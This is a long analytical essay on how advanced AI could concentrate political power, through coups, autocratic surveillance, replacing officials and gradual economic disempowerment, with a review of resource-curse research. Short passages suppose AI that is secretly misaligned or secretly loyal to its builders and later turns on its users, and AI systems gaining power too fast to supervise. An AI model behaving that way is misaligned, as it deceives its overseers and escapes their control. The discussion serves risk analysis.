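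These figures are one person's judgements. The author says the ranges are wide and that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies in a forecast, but it adds no evidence about how a superintelligent AI would affect politics.

The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving and alignment being solved. A reader who thought superintelligence had a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would get an overall probability of about 8% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23). That figure would cover only worlds in which both conditions hold. Davidson and colleagues point out that people could also stage a coup with AI that was secretly misaligned, and might rule for a while before the AI turned on them.

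Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus puts the figure this low mainly because a company's own government could stop it.

A head of government starts with a considerable advantage, because he already commands the army and the police and many officials are used to obeying him. An alliance between a head of government and a company is especially worrying because the government no longer restrains the company and the company no longer refuses the government's demands. Because this alliance is one of the two largest routes, company leaders play a part in more than 8 points of the risk.

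Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives reasons to doubt that governments will stay more powerful than AI companies. She argues that societies will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, by repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it, spotting new kinds of fraud, filtering out propaganda and defending against drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI to protect it from other armies. A government could then find it hard to act against the company that supplied its defences.

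A government's position would depend on whether it had an alternative supplier. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another, and a government could turn to a rival as long as that remains true. She considers the situation more precarious if AI begins to improve AI very quickly. nonplus's 8% therefore looks more reasonable if several companies remain close competitors than if one has pulled far ahead.

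### Watching the population

There is better evidence about using AI to keep power than about using it to take power, because autocracies have used AI for surveillance for about a decade. In the most careful early study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of local unrest in China with government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that public security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area.

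The effect of these purchases on unrest is harder to establish, because the places that buy the most surveillance may be the ones that expect the most trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest by less in places that had already invested heavily in the technology. This is good but not conclusive evidence that surveillance suppressed protest, since those places may have strengthened their policing in other ways that the data did not capture. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including commercial products. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the hope that autocracy would hold the technology back.

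*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports of the technology showed no such pattern. The imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but that does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that had already decided to crack down would have good reason to buy it.

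Both studies concern an older kind of AI that does little more than match faces. Later accounts describe broader systems. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Besides blocking foreign websites, China's censors now use algorithms to shape what people see within the country.

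Russia has adopted similar tools. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the head of the country's Investigative Committee announced that biometric software lets his investigators work through terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects, including people the committee accuses of "extremism". The announcement is weak evidence that the software is accurate, because the committee can count the suspects it has identified without counting how many of them are innocent.

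### False alarms and reluctant police

Those innocent people can also be a problem for the ruler. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold for flagging a person as a threat. A low threshold flags harmless people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. The article describes cycles in China in which the authorities tighten control and then abruptly loosen it.

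In a hypothetical city of 10 million adults, 1,000 are organising against the government and the police use AI to find them. At a low threshold, the system might flag 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else, giving the police a list of 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. At a higher threshold, it might flag 60% of the organisers and 0.01% of everyone else. The list would shrink to 600 organisers and about 1,000 other people, but it would miss 400 organisers. More accurate AI would improve both lists, but organisers are so rare that even a very low error rate would produce many false alarms.

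How much false alarms restrain a ruler depends on which innocent people are flagged. Xinjiang suggests that a state can tolerate enormous numbers of false alarms when they fall mostly on a minority with little political support elsewhere. Treating the capital's middle class the same way would be riskier. Surveillance can also deter people simply because they believe nothing escapes it, which is why the *Journal of Democracy* article recommends that democrats expose what the systems cannot do.

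Facial recognition can identify a ruler's opponents, but it cannot arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still rely on people to do the coercing, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Surveillance may keep a protest small enough for a few loyal units to handle. If a large crowd gathers anyway, the ruler again faces Singh's coordination game, in which each police commander has to guess what the others will do. The robots that Davidson and colleagues imagine would remove this reliance on people.

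### The choice between loyalty and competence

A ruler's own subordinates are often a greater danger to him than the public. Party officials, officers and other insiders run the state, and Fortune (2026) describes how dictators who open up their economies can alienate them by helping outsiders to rise. Strong insiders could remove the dictator, so he needs to keep their support.

The most able subordinates tend to be the most dangerous, since a general who can win a war can probably organise a coup. Autocrats have therefore often preferred loyal mediocrities, a problem political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. Suppose a ruler facing a war has a 20% chance of falling from power if he loses it. An able general has an 80% chance of winning the war but a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler. A mediocre general has a 50% chance of winning and a 2% chance of overthrowing him.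 The ruler's total risk of losing power is about 14% with the able general (4% from defeat plus 10% from a coup) and about 12% with the mediocre one (10% plus 2%). He therefore chooses the mediocre general, which raises his country's chance of losing the war from 20% to 50%.

Rulers who insist on loyalty also get poor information from their subordinates. The *Los Angeles Times* column *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, based on numerous sources, into how Xi Jinping's insistence on loyalty has affected the Chinese government. According to the column, officials hide bad news from him and sometimes invent good news, and the government struggles to respond to economic trouble, fill important posts or conduct ordinary diplomacy unless he gives explicit directions.

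Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argue that autocrats can avoid the trade-off by using AI either to watch their officials more closely or to replace them. In the example above, suppose that monitoring halves each general's chance of overthrowing the ruler. The total risk falls from 14% to 9% with the able general and from 12% to 11% with the mediocre one. The ruler now prefers the able general, so he is safer and has a better army.

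China tried the first approach with Zero Trust, a system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The officials could push back because the state still needed them to run things, which suggests that monitoring alone has limits. Monitoring also would not necessarily bring bad news to rulers, because an AI system that relies on frightened officials' reports about the economy will repeat their errors unless it has independent sources.

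Replacing officials with AI would deal with their resistance more thoroughly, and some governments say they intend to try it. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could take over the work of half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. Neither government has shown that it can do this.

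### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that replacing officials with AI would free a ruler from depending on other people. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that work for himself. He would depend on a much smaller group of engineers instead of a large number of officials. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes killed them. The engineers could decide which threats the ruler hears about, change whom the system marks for arrest, or quietly let it fail when a challenger appears.

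Russia's behaviour since 2022 shows that autocrats take this dependence seriously. When technology workers began to leave after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government excused them from conscription, cut their companies' taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It spread these benefits widely because it could not predict which engineers it would need or train replacements quickly.

The earlier example shows when replacement is worth the risk. An AI commander as capable as the able general, with no ambitions of its own, would leave the ruler with a 4% risk from defeat plus any risk from the engineers who maintain it. It is safer than the closely watched general, at 9%, only if the engineers' chance of bringing the ruler down is below 5%. Their chance could be higher than that, even though engineers do not normally command troops, because a small group of them could coordinate far more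 easily than an officer corps and an automated army would give them forces to command.

Most autocracies also cannot build frontier AI themselves. Gunitsky extends the argument to these countries, which will have to rent their systems from abroad. The Emirates' main AI project, for example, is a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Even in China, private companies rather than state agencies build the leading models.

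Rulers have long hired foreign guards because they have no local following and no relatives in a rival faction. The Byzantine emperors had their Varangian Guard, and Bahrain has staffed its police largely with Pakistanis. An American cloud company also lacks these local ties, but it answers to the American government. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. Renting AI may therefore protect a ruler from his own court while leaving him vulnerable to another state.

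### What if AI maintains itself?

Gunitsky and Schneier's objection depends on AI continuing to need people. Gunitsky expects that it will for the foreseeable future, though he has spoken to a prominent AI researcher who believes fully autonomous systems will arrive soon. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe involve AI that can do AI research. Such AI could presumably also repair and retrain itself, so an autocrat who had it could dismiss the engineers.

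A ruler who wanted self-maintaining AI would first have to get engineers to build it. Until the systems could run without help, he would depend on a few people whose work he could not check and who knew they would soon no longer be needed. They would have both the opportunity and a strong motive to make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. The engineers' leverage would therefore be greatest during the handover, and they would lose it only afterward. The ruler could have rival teams inspect each other's work, but he would then have to trust more people, or at least trust them not to collude.

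Foreign suppliers would keep some of their power for longer. If an autocrat rents AI that runs on servers abroad, the supplier can cut him off no matter how well the AI maintains itself. Nobody could remotely switch off an open-weight model running on his own hardware, but it might still contain a loyalty he failed to detect, and it would fall behind newer models if he could not train a successor. He would also need chips, which no country can yet make entirely by itself. His existing chips would keep working under an embargo, so the embargo would weaken him over years and might come too late to help anyone resisting him.

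A ruler who has replaced his generals, officials and engineers with AI also has nobody left to tell him if the systems stop doing what he wants. nonplus's estimate leaves out this danger because it assumes that alignment is solved. On that assumption, the objection from dependence is strong for a government that rents its AI and much weaker for one with a frontier developer on its own territory, at present chiefly the United States and China.

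## What happens to citizens' power if their work is no longer needed?

A ruler with AI that maintains itself could dismiss his generals, officials and engineers. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, a government could manage without nearly everyone else. This could happen in a democracy, without a coup or any plan to weaken its citizens. Citizens would keep their votes and legal rights, but refusing to work, pay taxes or fight would no longer hurt the government much.

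### Why governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state working in their interest. They steer it deliberately, mainly by voting, and they do the jobs that keep it from collapsing, so rulers have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's need for people may matter even more than elections, and that this need is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without people.

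States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Industrial economies required educated workers and mass armies required motivated recruits, so governments had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues believe this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education and the rule of law.

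*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens to people once AI can replace their labour, gives an older example, the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield and the rest of the population. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread to more people, and economic inequality fell.

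The argument that AI could reverse this has four steps:

1. Governments depend on people's work, taxes and military service.
2. People can withhold these things, which gives them leverage, and governments gain by investing in them.
3. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for most people. Governments and companies that adopt it outcompete those that do not.
4. People lose their leverage, and governments eventually stop serving them.

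The fourth step is the least certain, because people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to retire one day. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners are a minority in societies that still run on other people's labour. No country's experience yet shows what would happen if most voters, like pensioners, did little paid work.

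### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think advanced AI will be more like oil than the steam engine. Steam engines made workers more productive, whereas oil gives a government income that hardly depends on its people. A state funded mainly by such income, rather than by taxes on its citizens' work, is called a rentier state. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to lose their incentive to invest in people in a similar way once they can earn their money from AI. They call this the "intelligence curse."

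Suppose a government spends $1 billion on training that raises people's lifetime earnings by $4 billion. If it taxes those earnings at 30%, it gets back $1.2 billion, a $200 million profit. If competition from AI reduces the gain in earnings to $1 billion, the government gets back only $300 million, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop funding the training.

Drago and Laine accept that powerful institutions have two reasons to look after people: people bring in money, and they can threaten the institutions' hold on power through elections or revolt. Automation directly removes only the first reason. But they argue that competition between countries would wear down even a well-meaning government's support for its people. If one country taxed AI companies to fund a basic income for everyone, its companies might fall behind companies in a country that let them reinvest the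 money.

Drago and Laine expect economic incentives to outweigh culture and institutions in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies were rigidly hierarchical, while industrial economies rewarded states that educated people and gave them more freedom. Cultures and institutions can still resist economic pressure for a long time, and Drago and Laine agree that the Enlightenment also mattered to the rise of liberal democracy.

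### A government funded by five companies

Automation could change whose cooperation a government needs. In a hypothetical country that raises $100 billion a year, 11 million workers each pay $8,000 in wage taxes, or $88 billion in total. Companies pay the other $12 billion, and the largest of them pays $0.5 billion.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Five million people still have jobs, but their wages are lower and they pay only $4,000 each in tax, or $20 billion in total. Five AI companies pay $14 billion each, and all other companies together pay $10 billion, so the government still raises $100 billion.

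| Who stops paying | Revenue lost before | Revenue lost after |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the workers | $22 billion | $5 billion |
| The largest company | $0.5 billion | $14 billion |
| All the workers | $88 billion | $20 billion |

Before automation, about 16% of the workers could cost the government $14 billion by striking or emigrating. Afterwards, 70% of them would have to act together to cause the same loss, while any one of the AI companies could cause it alone.

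Companies may not gain all the leverage that workers lose. If a company can move its profits and data centres abroad, it can demand favourable laws in return for staying. If its data centres cannot move, the government can threaten to seize them, and the officials who command the police gain power instead. A boycott could still hurt the companies, and therefore the government, if households buy most of the companies' services, but it would do little if the customers were mainly other companies and the state.

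In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine compare this with the share of revenue from oil in Norway (about 30%) and Saudi Arabia (75%), and from mining in the Congo (about a third). They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold once other countries' revenue looks more like that of these three. But Norway and the Congo have similar shares and very different governments, so the measure shows how exposed a country is, not how much its people have been harmed.

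### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider process than the intelligence curse, which is mainly a theory about money. In what they call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. This can happen without anyone seizing power, and each decision that contributes to it can be sensible. For example, a company might delegate its purchasing to AI because its competitors have done so, a ministry might use AI to draft regulations because it is faster, and a lonely person might prefer an AI companion because it always responds patiently.

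The three systems can also weaken one another. As companies replace workers with AI, they become richer and can spend more on lobbying and advertising. Laws and public opinion then become more favourable to automation, so the companies grow richer still. The tobacco industry similarly used its profits for decades to influence governments and popular attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful influence can spread between systems as easily as helpful influence, so people should not count on a well-functioning state to correct problems in the economy.

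Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people no longer depend on an economy that doesn't need their work, but they now depend on the government. This gives the government economic leverage over its citizens at a time when they have lost the leverage that their work gave them.

Drago and Laine expect people to control the leading companies and governments, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power could pass to AI systems that work too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. If that happened, nearly all humans would lose influence, including the executives who had seemed to be gaining it. That outcome would not be dystopian in the sense used here, because no small group of people would rule.

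In milder versions of the process, people could be quite comfortable. The economy would grow, crime would fall and public services would improve. Politicians would still make the official decisions, but they would ask AI what to decide, how to write the law and what existing law means. Government would be harder to criticise because fewer citizens could understand it.

Hadshar's account for 80,000 Hours explains how elections could continue without deciding much. If AI companies supplied the vast majority of government revenue, politicians would have less incentive to serve voters and more to serve the companies. Very fast technological progress would make elections too infrequent to matter, since a government might take several irreversible decisions between them. Lobbying and misinformation would distort the votes people did cast. Strikes would also achieve little, because people would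 have no valuable labour to withhold.

Nobody has measured how likely democratic institutions are to collapse under a radically concentrated economy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats such a collapse as a tail risk (unlikely but very damaging). Carvalho also thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Does oil wealth make a country less democratic?

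Rentier states offer the best available test of whether governments neglect people they do not need to tax. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was an influential early statistical study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Most earlier work had looked only at the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian and researchers could not separate the effect of oil from that of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross found that reliance on oil exports was associated with authoritarian rule in other regions too. The same was broadly true of other mineral exports, but not of agricultural exports.

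Ross proposed three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy. AI revenue could plausibly have the first two effects.

The belief that people demand representation in return for taxes comes mainly from the history of England and France. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation had ever produced such demands in that region. Heavy taxes there had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, an end to governments' reliance on citizens' taxes would matter less in countries where taxation never gave citizens much political influence.

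Oil and autocracy could also be correlated because bad government makes countries dependent on oil. Conflict and corruption drive out other industries, which leaves oil as the main export. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) reports that the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found evidence for this explanation. They found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better institutions.

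In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised the broader objection that permanent, hard-to-measure differences between countries might explain both their oil dependence and their politics. They therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

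Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data contain little information about oil. Until the 1970s, a few international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and began to receive the money themselves.

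Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross found a fivefold difference when they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers. The effect persisted in models that, like Haber and Menaldo's, compared each country with its own past.

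Andersen and Ross also found a logical flaw in the count of 45 unharmed countries. Most of those countries became more democratic, but so did most of the world. If an oil state gains two points on a democracy scale while comparable states without oil gain eight, oil may have reduced its gain by six points.

Their reanalysis makes a fairly strong case that oil revenue has helped autocracies survive since about 1980. The evidence is not conclusive, because comparing each country with its own past does not rule out the effects of events specific to one region and period, such as the end of the Cold War in eastern Europe. The effect of oil may also be smaller in countries with an established oil industry, where Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* found that even large increases in mineral income made only a minor difference to the political system.

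Andersen and Ross consider the most credible version of the resource curse to be the claim that autocracies with large oil revenues are less likely to become democratic. This doesn't show that established democracies collapse when they find oil. The evidence therefore supports fears about AI in China or the Gulf states more than fears about AI in Germany or the United States.

### Why Norway escaped

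The political effect of oil appears to depend on the institutions a country has when it finds the oil. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik argued that ambitious people can get rich either by producing things or by grabbing a share of the resource income. Where institutions make grabbing easy, resources draw talent away from production, which slows growth, but this does not happen where institutions protect producers.

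Their study was about economic growth, so it does not by itself show that good institutions protect democracy. More direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine summarise. They found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic avoided the harm.

Norway is the usual example of an oil-rich country that has remained democratic. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and by the time it found oil it had an honest civil service, reliable courts and a press that scrutinised the government. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that countries without a similar history could easily copy Norway.

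A government can treat its citizens well without being democratic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and in both countries one autocrat ruled for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat, and a ruler could then cut the benefits he had granted.

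This evidence suggests that concentrated AI raises the risk to democracy more where institutions are weak, so a scenario model needs to let the effect of AI revenue vary with the strength of institutions. Suppose heavy reliance on AI revenue raises the chance of serious democratic decline from 20% to 40% where institutions are weak, but only from 4% to 5% where they are strong. A model that applied the average increase of 10.5 percentage points to both would greatly overstate the added risk in strong democracies and understate it in weak ones.

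Like Norway, today's democracies have the advantage of having built their institutions before the new revenue arrived. But oil gave Norway's government little more than money. AI companies might also supply the systems that officials use to draft laws and voters use to follow the news, so strong institutions might not stay strong on their own.

### How AI revenue differs from oil revenue

Hazem Beblawi's widely used definition of a rentier state, which Ross quotes, has three main conditions: foreigners pay the revenue, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it. AI revenue would probably meet the third condition. It would not meet the first in a country whose companies sell mostly to domestic customers, and it does not meet the second where private companies own the AI.

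Private ownership of AI companies could make a large difference to how much power citizens keep. In the data that Andersen and Ross examined, oil did not noticeably hinder democracy when private companies kept most of the profits. But those companies were mainly foreign and took the money out of the country, whereas an AI company that kept its profits at home could spend them on influencing its own government. Heavy taxes on AI companies might reduce inequality, but they would also give governments the same kind of revenue that oil nationalisation did, which could weaken democracy.

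AI income is also easier to move than oil income, because AI companies can shift their profits, run their models in foreign data centres or threaten to build their next data centre abroad. A government that depends on such a company may therefore have less bargaining power than one that owns an oilfield. But data centres need land, power and expensive chips, so much of the industry could not leave quickly.

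Other differences make AI more worrying than oil. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but a government still needs people to run its ministries and armed forces. AI could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Drago and Laine expect much less pressure to diversify away from AI, because it keeps improving and its supply does not run down.

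### Will people's work still matter?

Labour's share of income shows little sign so far of a long-term decline in the need for workers. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of America's gross domestic product has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite electrification, assembly lines and computers. They published the figure in January 2025, too early for it to reflect the effects of today's best AI systems.

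A stable share of income going to workers would not prove that they had kept their leverage. If a company dismissed half its staff and doubled the pay of the rest, its wage bill would be unchanged, but the dismissed workers would have lost all influence over it. Rising wages could also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. One possible reason is that people are valuable for the tasks AI cannot do, but as fewer of those tasks remain, too many people compete for them.

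It is very uncertain when people's work might no longer be needed. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116. The two questions sound similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. The survey also predates current AI systems.

Some economists and technologists expect people to keep preferring human teachers, nurses or musicians however good AI becomes. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but that governments will have no incentive to pay for schools. This assumes that governments fund schools mainly for the financial return. In a democracy, parents can also vote for schools they cannot afford themselves, so the reply is much more convincing for autocracies.

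Even so, lasting demand for human work would protect people's incomes better than their political influence, because not every job gives workers leverage. A strike by a thousand musicians would put little pressure on the government, but a strike by a thousand electricians at the country's data centres might stop the economy. A few essential workers could gain power as everyone else lost it, much like the engineers on whom autocrats may come to depend.

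### Taxing the gains in time

Voters could respond to job losses by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds. They would be in the best position to do this early, while governments still needed most of them. Norway's oil fund shows that a strong democracy can manage a large new source of income for the benefit of its people over decades.

The form of redistribution would affect how much power people kept. A government can cut a monthly benefit in its next budget, but it would find it harder to confiscate shares in AI companies that millions of people owned individually, particularly if courts protected their property. The problem that Kulveit and colleagues identify remains in both cases, because people still rely on the state to enforce their claims after it has stopped needing their work. Drago and Laine conclude that institutional reforms will not be stable on their own, and also want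 technology that keeps people economically useful.

### Would people accept a slow decline?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people are unlikely to lose their power without resisting, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. Public alarm can also create feedback that counters disempowerment, as the first losses lead to strikes, new parties and laws that slow automation.

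This criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss using the state to restrain the economy and explain why that might backfire. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict. They assume that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest, which is most plausible near the end of the process. They do not explain why people would stay passive before then.

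Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Neither movement stopped mechanisation, and Jedlička admits their direct effects were often short-lived. Workers threatened by AI may be better placed, because many are skilled professionals who know how to organise. The Writers Guild of America, for example, demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023.

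Jedlička imagines citizens divided between "AI loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, and groups who have lost work or independence because of it. Countries would also take different paths. In the European Union, labour protections and social security might soften the shock, while in China the Communist Party could control both the technology and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore expects many different futures instead of one worldwide decline.

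"Social singularity" is the paper's name for the point when society's reaction to the expected arrival of extremely advanced AI becomes strong enough to change how AI develops. This reaction could come before the technology, while people still have leverage. A mass strike against automation this year would seriously threaten any government.

A less smooth decline could still have the same outcome. Jedlička accepts that the result of such conflicts is indeterminate and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. A frightened government might also automate its police sooner than planned. A movement whose members still run the power stations and staff the police therefore has much more to bargain with than one that forms after AI has taken over those jobs.

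## Would spreading AI capability more widely lead to better outcomes?

If people can no longer restrain governments and companies by withholding their work, rival owners of AI might restrain them instead. Proposals to spread AI capability among more developers, countries and users are based on this hope. The risk is that one of the new owners could use it to kill many people. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends mainly on how much damage a single reckless actor could do and how well everyone else could defend themselves.

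### The case for dispersal

Competing developers have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it. Forethought, comparing one Western AGI project with several, adds that competitors may publish safety research to look responsible. Competition also pushes them to sell good models early and cheaply. Customers can then leave a supplier that raises its prices or slants its answers, and the rest of society does not fall too far behind the developers.

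Mistakes also do less damage when not every AI system makes them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, point out that a system used by many government agencies could make harmful decisions at scale. If ten regional benefits offices use the same model and it wrongly rejects claims from single parents, every office makes the same mistake, so none looks unusual. If the offices used several different models, some of the parents would get their money, and the difference between offices would alert officials to the fault.

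Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for spreading AI capability widely in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that restricting it to a few trusted developers would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters are a better place to stop fraud than the model. Their argument is weaker for dangers that arrive before defenders can prepare.

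Some advocates of dispersal want to speed up the development of defensive technologies, an approach known as d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration). Its best-known proponent is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, has published a scenario of how d/acc might work. In it, for example, local electricity networks sell services to the main grid in normal times but can disconnect and run alone when it fails. The institute acknowledges that protection could be unequal, since rich communities could afford several days of backup power while poorer ones remained vulnerable.

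Rivals can check each other only while none of them is too far ahead. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that a small lead is unlikely to bring dominance, because predicting rivals' actions becomes rapidly harder the further into the future one looks. If predicting each further step takes ten times as much computation, a developer with ten times its rival's computing power can predict only one step further. But even a lead gained by chance could become permanent, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leader might create barriers that make catching up practically impossible. These arguments are theoretical, and the leading developers are currently only months apart. Still, competition may not last without deliberate protection.

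### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were easy to make, a few people among millions would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments confiscate the materials and enforce a ban on them with informers, constant monitoring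 and summary executions. In his pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. Spreading a sufficiently destructive technology could therefore lead to either a dystopian or a fragmented outcome.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether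 the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger of spreading a technology depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use can do. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. An open-weight model that helped people write malware would therefore be much less dangerous than one that helped them design such a pathogen.

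Powerful technology isn't necessarily safe in a few hands, either. Bostrom imagines a world in which the side that struck first in a nuclear war could escape retaliation. Two governments might then start a war out of fear, even if neither wanted one. Ordinary self-interest may be enough to make a weapon dangerous when only two governments have it, whereas the danger of millions of people having it comes from the few with unusual motives.

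### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose each actor with highly capable AI has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *N* actors causes one that year is 0.998ᴺ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998ᴺ. This is about 1% a year with 5 actors and about 63% with 500.

The result changes enormously with the assumptions.

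| Assumption | 5 actors | 500 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actors, 0.2% each | 1.0% | 63% |
| One shared fault, with a 0.2% chance of appearing | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Five actors at 0.2%, any others at 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Independent actors, but defences stop 99% of catastrophes | 0.01% | 1.0% |

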